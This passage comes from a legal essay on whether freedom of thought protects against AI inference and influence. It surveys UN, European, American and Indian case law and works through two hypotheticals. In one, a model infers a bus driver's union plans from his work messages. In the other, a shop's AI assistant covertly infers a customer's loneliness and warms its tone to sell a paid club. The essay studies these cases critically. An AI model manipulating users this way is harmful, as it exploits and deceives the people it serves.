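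The Committee has relied on Article 18(1) more firmly in cases about conscience. In a case brought by Jong-nam Kim and other South Koreans, the UN Human Rights Committee (2013) found that the state had breached the article by punishing them for refusing military service. Shaheed draws on a separate opinion in that case to argue more broadly that the right protects thoughts which the authorities or the public consider offensive, and that it includes a right to stay silent without explaining why. Both points would help a person who does not want an AI system to examine her mind, but they come from one member of the Committee.

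At other times the Committee has used the phrase loosely. In *Toktakunov v. Kyrgyzstan* (2011), a man had asked his government for statistics on the death penalty. The Committee upheld his claim and wrote that "freedom of thought and expression" includes access to information held by the state. Shaheed points out that this wording follows the American Convention, which treats thought and expression as a single right.

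### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights' *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999) is the clearest example of a court avoiding a ruling on freedom of thought. Relatives of members of a group called CEIS had told the Catalan authorities that its leaders were changing followers' personalities and cutting them off from their families. In June 1984 police arrested several members. A judge ordered their release, but told the police to hand them over to their families and suggest psychiatric care, which was to be voluntary for adults.

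Officers drove six of them, all adults, to a hotel about 30 kilometres from Barcelona. Guards kept them there for ten days and did not let them leave their rooms for the first three. Wooden planks covered the windows. A psychologist and a psychiatrist allegedly tried to "deprogram" them, that is, to undo the group's influence on their beliefs. Spanish courts later acquitted the officials responsible, finding that they had meant well.

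The European Court found a breach of Article 5 of the European Convention, on physical liberty, and awarded each applicant 250,000 pesetas (about €1,500). It held unanimously that it did not need to examine Article 9 separately, because the detention was at the core of the complaint. A ruling on Article 9 would have required the judges to establish what the psychologist did, whether it was coercive and whether Spain was responsible for it, since Spain denied that any official had taken part in the deprogramming. The confinement was much easier to prove. But because the judgment rests on confinement, it does not help someone who faces the same pressure at home and is free to leave.

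The Court considered psychiatric pressure again in *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018). Doctors had kept a woman in a psychiatric hospital for weeks against her will. She attended a meditation centre linked to the Osho movement, and staff stopped her from meditating and pressed her to take a critical view of her beliefs. A doctor also discussed her case with journalists. This time the Court found a breach of Article 9, as well as a breach of her privacy. It reasoned that Lithuanian law gave no basis for holding and treating her in this way. As in *Kang*, the judges applied a test for qualified rights, since under an absolute right it would not matter whether a statute had authorised the pressure.

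Shaheed cites two European decisions as evidence that "thought" extends beyond religion, but neither protected the claimant. In *Russian Conservative Party of Entrepreneurs v. Russia* (2007), officials had removed a party from the ballot, and a voter complained that he could no longer vote for it. The Court described his intention as a thought within the forum internum, which nobody could prove or disprove until he acted on it. It counted this against him and rejected his claim under the right to free elections. A system that predicts votes from browsing records shows that other people can act on an unexpressed intention long before election day, although its predictions would not prove the intention and so would not refute the Court's point.

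The other decision, *Salonen v. Finland* (1997), came from the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the Court. Finnish authorities had refused to register the name that two parents chose for their daughter. The Commission accepted that the choice of a name could count as a thought, but it declared the complaint inadmissible. If a preference for a name is a thought, an employee's plan to resign might be one too, although an inadmissibility decision from 1997 is weak authority for that.

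The Court has been much more active in cases about revealing beliefs. *Sinan Işık v. Turkey* (2010) concerned a member of the Alevi religious community whose identity card gave his religion as "Islam". He asked the authorities to write "Alevi" instead, and they refused. By the time of the judgment, Turkish law allowed people to leave the religion box empty. The Court still found a breach of Article 9, because a card with an empty box also sets its holder apart and lets an official draw conclusions about his beliefs.

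*Grzelak v. Poland* (2010) applied similar reasoning to a boy's school report, which had a line in place of a mark for "religion/ethics" because the school offered him no ethics class. Readers could infer that he had not attended religious instruction. The Court found that Poland had discriminated against him in his freedom of religion. In both cases the Court objected that others could infer something about a person's beliefs from a blank space on an official document. These judgments come closest to a European rule on inference from behavioural data, but they concern religion and paperwork that people could hardly avoid.

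The protection is also not absolute. In *Wasmuth v. Germany* (2011), a man objected that an entry on his wage-tax card showed his employer that he did not belong to a church that levied tax. The Court accepted that this interfered with his right not to disclose his beliefs, but considered it proportionate because the state needed the entry to collect church tax. Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen observe in *The Right to Mental Privacy* (2025) that the Court has treated identity cards, tax forms and religious oaths as matters of manifesting a belief, which states may limit. Together with *Mockutė*, these cases support Roberts' doubt that the Court clearly separates an inner sphere with absolute protection from an outer one that states may limit.

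Most Article 9 litigation is about religious practice. The European Court of Human Rights' guide to the article has headings for worship, religious clothing and ritual slaughter, but none for thought on its own. The court's *Article 9* (2026) lists the two latest judgments chosen for the guide's next edition, which follow the same pattern. One, from June 2026, concerns Jehovah's Witnesses who had tried for years to reach an agreement with the Italian state. The other, from July, concerns detainees in Switzerland who asked for a vegan diet on ethical grounds.

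### The United States and Canada

The United States Constitution does not mention freedom of thought, so American judges derive it from the First Amendment, which protects speech and religion. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) began when police searched a man's home for evidence of illegal betting and found obscene films. Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction and held that a state may not punish someone merely for having obscene material at home, because the state has no legitimate interest in controlling a person's private thoughts.

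In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down parts of a federal law against computer-generated images that appeared to show children in sexual situations but involved no real child. The government argued that such images might encourage abusers. The Court replied that the state may not ban speech to control people's private thoughts, and called the right to think "the beginning of freedom".

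In both cases the state had punished possession or speech, and the Court reasoned that the real target was thought. Freedom of thought therefore limits the purposes a law may have. That limit would matter if a government made it a crime to have a certain score on an extremism detector. It would matter much less to the employee, because the First Amendment binds only the government and her employer is a private company. The company is also trying to plan for vacancies, not to control her thoughts.

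Section 2(b) of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms explicitly protects freedom of thought, belief, opinion and expression, but section 1 lets legislatures place reasonable limits on any Charter right. *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) concerned a man charged with possessing child pornography, including stories. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the possession offence as a reasonable limit, but created an exception for material that a person makes alone and keeps only for personal use, such as a diary or a drawing. One reason was that punishing private writing comes close to punishing thought. The judges wrote that in many cases "our thoughts become choate only through their expression", meaning that people often find out what they think by putting it into words.

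*Sharpe* shows that a court can give thought special weight and still balance it against other interests. The court protected the private diary because it posed little risk to children and mattered a great deal to its author. Shaheed is wary of giving expressed thoughts absolute protection, since this could undo the limits that international law allows on expression.

The American case closest to the employee's is *Long Beach City Employees Association v. City of Long Beach* (1986). The Californian city had told its workers to take polygraph tests while it investigated missing money. State law banned private employers from demanding such tests but exempted public ones. California's Supreme Court ruled for the workers, holding that the tests intruded on the privacy of the mind, which the state constitution protects, and that the city had no sufficient reason to give public employees less protection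 than private ones. The court recognised mental privacy at work, but as part of a privacy right that an employer could override with a strong enough reason.

### India's ruling on lie detectors and brain tests

Chile's Supreme Court ruled on a commercial brain-scanning headset in *Girardi v. Emotiv* (2023). Outside Chile, the judgment that comes closest to addressing technical mind-reading is *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, which India's Supreme Court issued in 2010. Indian investigators had been using three techniques on suspects and witnesses without their consent.

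- In narcoanalysis, a doctor injects a drug such as sodium pentothal, and investigators question the person while they are only half conscious.
- A polygraph records breathing, blood pressure and sweating as the person answers questions. The examiner treats certain changes as signs of lying.
- In a brain electrical activation profile, electrodes on the scalp record activity while the person hears or sees details of the crime. The examiner then infers whether the person remembers taking part. The person does not have to say anything.

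The Court held that compelling people to take these tests violated the right against self-incrimination in Article 20(3) of India's constitution. Defenders of the tests had compared them with fingerprinting and blood sampling, which police may carry out by force. The Court rejected the comparison because a fingerprint is useful for matching with another print, whereas a polygraph chart or brain recording is useful only for what it indicates about the person's knowledge. It therefore treated the results as testimony, even when the person had stayed silent.

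The Court also found a violation of Article 21, which protects personal liberty. It distinguished physical privacy, which the police may invade through arrest and search, from the privacy of the mind. It found that no existing power to search the body allowed the state to extract what a person knows. People may still volunteer for the tests, but a court may not admit the results as evidence, because the person does not consciously control the responses. It may admit other evidence that investigators find using the results.

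*Selvi* matters for AI systems because the judges focused on what the examiner was trying to learn, not on whether the suspect had spoken. On that reasoning, an inference about someone's knowledge can be as intrusive as a forced confession. The judges also doubted the tests' accuracy, but they did not excuse the state on the ground that an unreliable test reveals nothing.

The case has limited reach because Article 20(3) protects people facing criminal charges, and because the police had forced their subjects to take part. The employee faced no charge, and her employer used records she had already produced at work. The Court's remarks on the privacy of the mind are broader, but they concerned people who were connected to a machine or drugged by a doctor.

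The preamble to India's constitution promises "liberty of thought", but the Court based its decision on self-incrimination and personal liberty. European judges would have a better textual basis for using freedom of thought against such methods. Ligthart and colleagues quote the preparatory papers for Article 9 of the European Convention, which state that the article should protect people from police methods that "rob the suspect or accused person of control of his intellectual faculties".

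### Why courts prefer other rights

One reason is that judges can order a remedy once they have found one violation, and a second finding would seldom change much for the claimant. The Committee gave this as its reason in Park's and Lee's cases, as did the European Court in *Riera Blume*.

Judges also have established questions to ask when they apply other rights. In a privacy case about personal data, the European Court considers the nature of the records, what they can reveal, the context in which someone collected and kept them, and how others use them. In the employee's case, a court would look at her chat messages and calendar, the 80 per cent score, why she used the office software and the promotion she might lose. Her lawyer could produce evidence on each. Courts have no such list for freedom of thought, and they would first have to decide whether a plan to resign counts as a thought.

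The European Court increasingly treats a right not to speak as part of freedom of expression, which is qualified, rather than freedom of thought, which is absolute. In *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), it found a violation because the state had compelled people to express a message they disagreed with. According to Ligthart and colleagues, the Court also uses freedom of expression when the law requires witnesses to reveal what they remember about a crime, as in *Wanner v. Germany* (2018). A memory is a mental state by almost any definition. If the Court had placed it under freedom of thought, no judge could order a reluctant witness to testify, however serious the crime.

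Courts are probably cautious mainly because each new example of an absolutely protected thought would bind judges in later cases that they cannot foresee. This gives them good reason to rely on a right that allows more flexibility. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes compromises. *Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024) concerned a Jehovah's Witness who received blood transfusions during emergency surgery although she had refused them. The Court found a violation of Article 8, on private life, "read in the light of" Article 9. Her beliefs therefore influenced the outcome, but the Court decided the case under a qualified right.

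Historically, judges could also praise freedom of thought without working out its limits because nobody could read or steer a mind. Pin, in *Freedom of Thought and Conscience and the Challenges of AI* (2023), recalls that the English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that no court can "search the heart" and that the law therefore cannot punish what it cannot know. Pin concludes that most of what judges have said about freedom of thought is dicta, remarks that neither decide the case nor bind later courts. The cases he surveys are mainly about indoctrination, punishment for particular thoughts and forced medication, and they offer little guidance on systems that profile people and then quietly change what they see.

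Park, Lee and the six people in the Spanish hotel all won without a finding on freedom of thought, which would probably not have brought them more compensation. But the lack of such findings harms later claimants. Ligthart and colleagues find nothing in the law or the case law that a judge could use to decide when an interference with mental privacy is serious enough for absolute protection. They compare this with the European Convention's ban on torture and ill-treatment, which is also absolute. There the Court asks whether the treatment reached a "minimum level of severity", a standard it has developed case by case. It cannot develop a similar standard for freedom of thought while it decides such cases under other rights.

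## Does inferring a thought violate the right?

Courts have not settled whether inferring a person's thoughts, without asking for them, interferes with freedom of thought. If it does, no purpose can justify it, because the right is absolute. If inference falls only under the right to privacy, an employer or a police force may infer what people think whenever it has a lawful and proportionate reason. The dispute is therefore about which mental states count as thoughts and which ways of learning about them count as interference.

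Suppose a city's transport department wants to know whether one of its bus drivers intends to join a trade union. He does, but he has told nobody. The department could find out in any of these ways:

- A manager threatens to dismiss him unless he answers, and he admits it.
- A manager opens his locker and reads his private diary, which records the plan.
- The department runs an AI model over his work messages. None of them mentions a union, but he has asked colleagues about overtime rules and disciplinary hearings, and the model reports that he probably intends to join one.

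The department is a public body, so the Covenant binds it directly. Article 22 protects the driver's right to join a union, no matter how the department learned of his plan. Freedom of thought might also protect the plan while it is still only in his head.

### The narrow reading: only compulsion counts

The narrow reading starts from the UN Human Rights Committee's statement that no one can be compelled to reveal his thoughts. The threat compels the driver, but neither the manager with the diary nor the model makes him do anything, so on this reading those two cases raise only a question of privacy.

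UN bodies already discuss inference as a privacy issue. Ligthart and colleagues, in their chapter on mental privacy, cite a 2018 report on privacy by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, which covers technologies that make inferences about people's "physical and mental characteristics". The High Commissioner says that merely collecting data about someone's life affects their privacy, because they lose some control over that data. They also quote the legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, who argues that a general right to privacy already implies privacy of the mind, and that anyone who disagrees must show how the mind differs from, say, the bedroom. Bublitz was criticising proposals for a new right to mental privacy, but his challenge also applies to those who would treat inference as a matter of freedom of thought instead of privacy.

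Freedom of expression does not help the driver much. It includes a freedom not to express oneself, but Ligthart and colleagues point out that this probably protects only people who have to do something that counts as expression. The driver does not have to do anything for the model to work. The absolute right to hold opinions raises the same difficulty. The Human Rights Committee reads it as including a freedom not to express an opinion, so the chapter concludes that privacy of opinion is, strictly speaking, absolute under the Covenant. The driver's view that the department underpays its staff is an opinion, but the model does not make him express it.

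In *Rethinking the Right to Freedom of Thought*, Ligthart, Bublitz and colleagues (2022) warn against assuming that freedom of thought, as the law stands, covers mental privacy, because absolute protection needs a compelling justification. They accept that mind-reading technology may give good reasons to extend the absolute right to cover some invasions of privacy, and they suggest those that reveal political opinions as a possible example.

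Someone who reads the right narrowly, as protection only against compulsion, still has to explain how the manager's threat differs from a witness summons, which also compels a person to reveal a mental state.

### The broad reading: inference defeats silence

In *Rethinking Freedom of Thought for the 21st Century* (2017), the barrister Susie Alegre argues that people can no longer tell which thoughts they are offering to the world and which ones others are extracting. Websites record what users look at without "liking" it and how long they linger. She concludes that using data to read and predict people's characters, thoughts and moods is "arguably an interference" with the right.

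One of Alegre's examples is a car insurer that in 2016 wanted to use young drivers' Facebook posts to set the price of their policies. It reportedly planned to treat short sentences, lists and fixed meeting times as signs of conscientiousness, and frequent exclamation marks as a possible sign of overconfidence. Facebook refused access under its privacy policy. Alegre thinks such an analysis could also fall under freedom of thought.

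*The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) calls this kind of inference "behavior-reading". It argues that humans evolved both to guess one another's thoughts and to conceal their own, and that they lie better than they detect lies. Adults, for instance, catch children's lies only slightly more often than chance. Behavior-reading gets around this defense. If the manager threatens the bus driver, the driver can still say no and hope to be believed. If a model infers his thoughts, nobody has to ask him a question, so he has no chance to lie. A rule against the threat alone would protect him from a method he has some chance of resisting, but not from inference, which he may never find out about.

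A defender of the narrow reading can reply that compulsion is also wrong because it forces a person to reveal his own thoughts, even if the manager already knows the answer. This explains why the threat is a distinct wrong, but it does not show that using the model to infer the thought is a lesser wrong.

McCarthy-Jones's main argument for mental privacy is that people who cannot keep their thoughts private will start to censor them. He has to show that exposure changes what people think as well as what they say. He cites an experiment by Eriksen and Kuethe in which participants said whatever came to mind in response to 15 words and received electric shocks after five of their answers. In a later round without shocks, they gave those answers less often, and some did not realise why. He also cites Marthews and Tucker, who found that internet searches for terms that might get someone into trouble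 with the government fell by 10 per cent after the June 2013 revelations about mass surveillance.

Neither result quite proves his point. Electric shocks are very different from a model that reads messages about overtime. The fall in searches shows a change in thinking only if a search is itself a thought, as McCarthy-Jones believes. Even if it isn't, people who stop looking things up have less information to think with, which is still worrying. The argument also depends on people suspecting that someone is watching, so a model that the department kept secret would do less of this damage, though it would hardly be more acceptable.

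### Which mental states count

Whether the driver has a claim may also depend on what the model infers about him. It might infer that he is discontented, that he sympathises with unions or that he intends to join one this month. Under Nita Farahany's distinction between rich thoughts and lower-level states such as emotions, only the intention is clearly a thought. She appears to accept that example, since Shaheed cites her submission for the warning that employers who monitor workers' brain activity might punish them for thoughts about unionising.

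The distinction is easy to evade, because the department could drop the third report and use the discontent score to pick out likely union members. Farahany's best defence is that absolute protection for every mood would be absurd, since managers cannot help noticing that someone looks fed up. That is a good reason not to protect moods as such, but it doesn't justify ignoring what the department is using the score to find.

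Ligthart (2025), in *What is thought, or what should it be?*, separates thoughts by their importance instead. On this "Moderate view", the right mainly covers thoughts that have a major impact on how a person lives, such as political and philosophical convictions. Ligthart relies on the drafting of the Universal Declaration, where delegates added "thought" to protect such views. The argument also relies on the European Court's repeated statement that Article 9 covers only views with enough cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance.

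Bublitz replies that the Court developed this formula in cases about acting on a belief. Judges have reason to be strict in those cases because someone whose belief qualifies may gain an exemption from a general duty, such as military service. Keeping a thought to oneself involves no such exemption and rarely affects anyone else. Ligthart answers that Article 9 protects the manifestation of religion and belief but not of thought, so when the Court applies the formula to "thought", it must mean inner thought. This is the better reading of the Court's words, but Ligthart concedes that the Court has never applied them in a case about inner thought and that there may be good reasons to protect more.

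On the Moderate view, the driver's protection could depend on his motives. A belief in collective bargaining would probably qualify, but a wish for the union's free legal advice might not, even though the department would learn the same fact about him in either case. The European Court has described an intention to vote as a thought within the forum internum, which helps him because joining a union is more like voting than like choosing socks. Ligthart would probably exclude the choice of socks, but Alegre considers even a decision about their colour capable of protection. O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, count all unmanifested mental activity as thought, including wishing and desiring.

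### A test of seriousness

Bublitz also defines thought broadly, but he limits the right differently. According to Ligthart, he would find an infringement only where the interference has some "intensity or gravity". A judge would consider the importance of the thought, the nature of the interference and the intrusiveness of the method. For Bublitz, the main trigger is revealing a thought that the person has not manifested through voluntary actions such as speech. He thinks brain imaging may be serious enough because it bypasses the person instead of persuading or forcing them to speak.

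This test is hard to apply to the driver's messages. He wrote them voluntarily, so perhaps the department has only interpreted what he chose to say, but he did not choose to say that he was joining a union. Bublitz points out that brain imaging exploits people's lack of control over the physical correlates of thought. Similarly, the driver controls his words but cannot know which of them correlate with joining a union. He could, however, keep his messages short or speak to colleagues in person, whereas nobody can switch off their brain activity. He therefore has less control over what the model infers about him than he would in an ordinary conversation, but more than he would in a brain scan.

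In their chapter, Ligthart and colleagues explore a similar test in more detail. For the sake of argument, they assume a broad definition of thought, so that freedom of thought and privacy protect the same mental states. To help a judge decide which right applies, they propose four factors, drawing on the severity threshold in the European Court's ill-treatment cases. They leave out the purpose of the interference because the right would no longer be absolute if a judge could ask whether the department had a good enough reason.

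The chapter is about brain scans that predict reoffending, so applying its factors to work messages goes beyond what it covers. The results would be roughly as follows.

**Control.** The driver does not know about the model and cannot refuse it. But according to the chapter, even brain scans probably don't remove all control in most cases, because the person normally has to perform a task or at least not sabotage the test. Its clearest example of a complete loss of control is hacking a brain-computer interface. Inferring thoughts from messages the driver typed himself is a weaker case of lost control.

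**The interest in secrecy.** A plan to join a union is closer to a political opinion than to a preference for tea over coffee, the chapter's example of a trivial mental state.

The chapter draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's view that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. The driver wrote to colleagues about working conditions, not to help his employer look for union members.

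The philosopher Robert Goodin argues that those who can greatly affect another person's interests have a special responsibility to protect those interests. The driver depends on the department for his income.

The last three factors favour the driver and the first is doubtful. The chapter does not assign weights to the factors and calls for more research, so a judge who used it could decide either way.

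| How the department learns of the plan | Narrow reading | Broad reading | Seriousness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of dismissal | Violation | Violation | Probably a violation |
| Private diary | Privacy only | Violation if the diary is part of his thinking | Doubtful, because he wrote the plan down |
| Model run over work messages | Privacy only | Arguably a violation, even if nobody acts on the result | Open |

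### Does a prediction reveal an actual thought?

Shaheed observes that predictive systems, by their nature, do not reveal "actual" thoughts. This might seem to mean that the department has only a probability and that the driver's mind remains private.

Like AI inference, other ways of learning someone's thoughts are uncertain. A frightened worker may give a false answer under questioning. A worker's diary may record a mood that passed by morning, and a manager who reads it has to infer that the worker still means what he wrote. If a thought counted as revealed only when it was known for certain, even interrogation could not force someone to reveal one.

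The objection is partly right. Suppose a third of the drivers intend to join the union and the department's model flags drivers at random. About a third of its flags will be correct, but the department will have learned nothing about any individual driver. An inference discloses a thought only to the extent that it improves on what the department could have assumed about any driver. Current systems are weak at inferring unstated intentions, so many of their scores disclose fairly little.

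### Wrong inferences and punishment

Accuracy matters much less once someone acts on the inference, because in Shaheed's view punishing someone for a wrongly inferred thought may also violate the right. Suppose the model flags 100 drivers, 60 of whom intend to join, and the department cuts overtime for all 100. The department has arguably exposed the plans of only 60 drivers, but on this view it may have violated the right of all 100.

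The department arguably violated the freedom of thought of the other 40, even though they never had the thought. The strongest reason is that if workers can lose pay for appearing to favour a union, all of them have to avoid that appearance, including those still making up their minds. Excusing mistakes would also reward the department for buying a bad model, and would give the least protection to the people such systems misread most often. Shaheed cites a 2018 study in which some emotion recognition systems wrongly labelled black faces as angry twice as often as white ones.

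A claim about punishment also has a practical advantage. A driver who complains that the model revealed his plan may have to tell the court that he had the plan, which he wanted to keep private. If he complains about punishment, he only needs to show why he lost his overtime.

That can still be difficult, as McCarthy-Jones's account of *Doe v. City of Lafayette* shows. A convicted sex offender had sexual thoughts about children in a city park in Indiana and left without approaching them. An anonymous source told officials, and the city banned him from all its parks, although he was no longer serving a sentence or on probation. Three federal appeal judges ruled that the city had punished him for "pure thought". Eleven judges then reheard the case and upheld the ban, reasoning that the city had acted because of what he did, not what he thought. The transport department could similarly claim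 that it was reacting to the driver's messages. But that defence becomes harder to believe if its records contain the label "likely to join a union" next to the decision to cut his overtime.

### When a manager makes the same inference

People routinely infer one another's thoughts. If the driver's supervisor sees him having coffee with a union organiser three days in a row, she may conclude that he is about to join. Hardly anyone would call that a violation of an absolute right. Juries also infer what defendants intended, and criminal law could not work if they didn't. If supervisors and juries may make such inferences, defenders of the broad reading have to explain what changes when a model makes them.

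The jury is the easier case because it infers the intention behind something the defendant has already done or begun to do, whereas the driver has only asked about overtime and disciplinary hearings.

McCarthy-Jones offers two differences between the supervisor and a machine. He describes technological mind-reading as "supra-natural", because it overcomes defences that work against other people, and he argues that it creates a large imbalance of power. He also notes that EU data protection law exempts what individuals do in purely personal life but covers companies that process people's data. This exemption does not separate people from machines, because the supervisor is at work and so falls outside it too. The "supra-natural" claim is also premature for an individual's plans, which current systems infer poorly unless the person states them.

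The machine's clearer advantage is scale. A supervisor knows a few drivers and forgets most of what they say, while a model can analyse years of messages from every driver. Defenders of the narrow reading can accept this and still argue that privacy law should deal with it, because courts applying privacy law are used to judging differences of degree. UN bodies, for example, already recognise that combining enough metadata can reveal private preferences.

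The strongest reply is a thought experiment by Bublitz, which McCarthy-Jones reports. In the future, the authorities might monitor banks, airports and parks for outward signs of particular mental states to deter people from having them. Bublitz calls such places "zones of restricted freedom of thought". One observant supervisor cannot create such a zone, but a system that covers every channel a workforce uses might. The right could still be absolute if a violation depends on degree, since the ban on torture is absolute and has a severity threshold. Bublitz's scenario is a weaker comparison when nobody is trying to discourage the thought, as when a model infers which routes drivers would enjoy.

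### Diaries, searches and the extended mind

The diary is a hard case if only unexpressed thoughts get absolute protection. O'Callaghan and Shiner (2021), in *The right to freedom of thought in the European Convention*, hold that the right is absolute when the integrity of a person's inner life is at stake, and they treat manifested thoughts separately. If writing in a diary counts as manifesting a thought, the driver's most private record could get less protection than a plan he never wrote down.

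McCarthy-Jones avoids this result by treating the diary as part of the driver's thinking. He relies on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that the mind can extend beyond the skull. If an object does something that we would call thinking if it happened in the head, they count it as part of the thinking. Working out a sum on paper is one example, and rearranging Scrabble tiles to find a word is another. As McCarthy-Jones reports them, they set three conditions for treating something as part of a person's mind:

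1. It is a constant in the person's life, and they rarely act without consulting it.
2. They can get information from it directly and without difficulty.
3. They automatically accept what they find there.

Clark and Chalmers thought that internet use in 1998 would probably fail these conditions. McCarthy-Jones argues that smartphones have changed this and concludes that "Internet searches have become thought." In his view, these searches deserve absolute protection, as do diaries and notebooks.

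The argument proves less than he wants. Many people check search results rather than automatically accepting them. If the driver writes in his diary on Sunday evenings and hardly ever rereads it, the diary fails the first condition. The argument also proves too much. An older colleague whom the driver trusts and consults before every decision might meet all three conditions, yet a manager who asked her a question would not be interfering with the driver's mind. The argument would also put every search history beyond the reach of a court order.

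McCarthy-Jones recognises this last difficulty. He imagines a judge granting a warrant for a "mental search", in which an algorithm analyses all of a person's data, and says it is not obvious that the law should rule this out. Someone who accepts the implied limitations proposed in *Reconsidering the absolute nature of the right to freedom of thought* could treat a diary as thought and still allow a few such warrants. Another reply is to confine the argument to objects that function as a particular person's memory or reasoning. A notebook that someone with dementia relies on all day is a convincing case, because a manager who read it would come close to reading the person's memory. But the bus driver wrote his work messages to communicate with other people, so he has no claim against the model even under a generous version of the extended mind.

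## When does influencing a person's thinking violate the right?

An AI system can infer a thought without changing it, but influence is meant to change what someone thinks or wants. People influence one another all the time, so an absolute right to freedom of thought can forbid only some kinds of influence.

Suppose a man who has just moved to a new city chats with an online shop's AI assistant most evenings. He asks for recipes for one, keeps chatting after he has paid and mentions that he has had a quiet week. The assistant infers that he is probably lonely. Its messages become longer and warmer, and start recommending the shop's members' club, at £15 a month, as a place where people like him make friends. He joins. He knew he was talking to the shop's software, but not that it had changed its sales pitch because he seemed lonely.

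### Coercion, modification and manipulation

Shaheed reports three kinds of impermissible alteration, and coercion is the easiest to rule out here. Human rights law has no single definition of coercion, but national laws generally require force, or a threat that puts the victim in immediate and reasonable fear and makes them act against their will. The man could have closed the app and would have lost only the conversation.

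Modification acts directly on the brain. Doctors already do this with patients' consent in deep brain stimulation, which uses implanted electrodes. The victim may not notice any force or threat, so a rule that bans only coercion would not cover it. Some scholars would also count forcing someone to take psychoactive drugs as modification. The shop's messages affected the man's brain only as any reading does, and he could understand them and disagree.

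That leaves manipulation, which one definition quoted by Shaheed describes as "interference with the processes of understanding" that leads people to form biased beliefs. But persuasion also engages these processes, which makes the two hard to distinguish.

Ordinary persuasion, which the Covenant's drafters excluded from coercion, does not violate the right. One organisation told Shaheed that the right does not "shield the individual from the thoughts of others". Parents coax children to eat vegetables, companies advertise and governments nudge people to become organ donors. If all this violated an absolute right, a government could not run a vaccination campaign even during an epidemic. People also need others' arguments to think well, so a right that kept those arguments out would defeat its own purpose. But some of the scholars Shaheed cites regard persuasion as only presumptively legitimate,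 so a court would still have to examine how the persuasion worked.

### Four factors applied to the shopping assistant

Shaheed suggests that such an assessment could consider consent, concealment, unequal power and harm, among other things.

When the man opened his account, he ticked a box that allowed the shop to personalise its offers. He probably expected it to use his past purchases. Consent can be explicit or tacit, but it has to be free and informed. Nobody had told him that the shop estimated how lonely he was, so he could hardly have given informed consent to a pitch based on that estimate.

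An intended influence is concealed if a reasonable person would not be aware of it. The man knew, as any adult would, that the shop's assistant was there to sell things, but he did not know its method. He might have discounted a salesman's flattery, but he had no reason to discount friendliness that he took for the assistant's normal tone. A notice saying "We are showing you this because you seem lonely" would have revealed the method, but few shops would be willing to display it. Labelling the messages as advertising would not have been enough.

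The shop also has more power than its customer. It can compare thousands of conversations and keep whichever wording sells best, while the customer sees only his own and cannot inspect or correct the shop's estimate. Shaheed asks whether the stronger party promotes one narrative and excludes others, and whether the recipient can readily change or appeal this. The customer can at least shop elsewhere, but a pupil cannot switch apps if the school requires a particular one.

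Harm is the most disputed factor. Some commentators count influence as manipulation only if it harms the person, while others think harm only makes manipulation worse. The club costs £180 a year, which may be a waste of money or a bargain, depending on whether he makes friends there. But suppose the assistant had used the same hidden estimate to steer him to a free walking group, and he had enjoyed it. Commentators who require harm would find no manipulation. On the other view, the messages might still have impaired his freedom of thought if they undermined his rational decision-making.

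The importance of each factor can vary. Shaheed says, for example, that unequal power might matter most when digital content filtering influences children, whereas a claim against a parent might need proof of harm. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child called on states to ban digital practices that manipulate or otherwise intrude on children's thinking, such as using automated systems to influence their emotions or conduct. The case against the shop would be much stronger if the customer were a lonely 12-year-old.

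For the 45-year-old, the first two factors count clearly against the shop and unequal power counts somewhat against it, so it is fair to call what the shop did manipulation. But the factors include no threshold at which manipulation violates an absolute right, and a judge who weighs them is doing much the same as a judge in a privacy case.

They also give an odd result when the estimate is wrong. If the man was not lonely and ignored the offer, the shop tried to manipulate him but did not alter his thinking. Punishing someone for a thought they never had may violate the right, because the punishment is real, but a failed attempt to change a thought is harder to describe as altering it.

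### A right to mental self-determination

Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel have proposed a broader right. *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* (Douglas and Forsberg, 2021) describes it as a right to mental self-determination that would protect people against manipulation and other severe mental interference by the state or private parties. It would also include a positive freedom to determine the content of one's own thoughts and consciousness. Bublitz and Merkel's examples of interference include a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant, an online shop that uses subliminal images, and the covert use of an implanted electrode to change someone's brain activity.

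They find it strange that cutting another person's hair can be a crime while deliberately causing mental suffering often is not. They also argue that because governments obviously must not use brain technology to change people's beliefs, even painlessly, there must be a right against it. Douglas and Forsberg consider that inference too quick. States might have to refrain simply because such interference usually does more harm than good, and this would not require a right.

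Douglas and Forsberg offer a better argument, based on two imaginary cases. In one, a barista secretly adds a mild antidepressant to the coffee of a customer who looks sad, and his mood improves for a few hours. In the other, she adds a mild asthma drug to the coffee of a customer who looks wheezy, and he breathes more easily. She interferes with the customer's body to a similar degree each time, but giving the antidepressant seems more seriously wrong, or wrong in an additional way. A separate duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain the difference. Douglas and Forsberg claim only that this is a reason to consider a new legal right, not that it justifies one.

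They also expect "immense difficulties" in defining the right's scope, and they look to the law on bodily integrity for guidance. Waving a hand near someone's arm may stir the hairs on it, but the effect is too small to violate bodily integrity. The means also matter. Spiking someone's drink to make him retch violates his bodily integrity, but telling him a disgusting story that has the same effect does not.

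On this analogy, the shop resembles the storyteller because it used only words. But the storyteller's listener hears everything that is meant to affect him, while the man could not see the estimate that determined which words he received. Douglas and Forsberg leave open which means of influence would violate the right, so the analogy does not settle the man's case.

This uncertainty would be tolerable if the right were qualified, because a court that read "mental interference" too broadly could still find a health campaign justified. An absolute right allows no such justification, so the definition has to exclude every acceptable influence in advance. Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024), in *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity*, concludes that freedom of thought covers manipulation in theory but has done little against it in practice, partly because the right is so abstract and ambiguous.

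### Exploitation as an alternative test

According to Ligthart (2025), in *Enslaving Minds*, vague wording is only part of the problem. Philosophers generally regard manipulation as a wrong that can sometimes be justified, for example when a government nudges people towards vaccination. An absolute right allows no justification, so it cannot sensibly prohibit all manipulation. Some scholars also define manipulation as hidden influence on decisions, which would include much harmless marketing.

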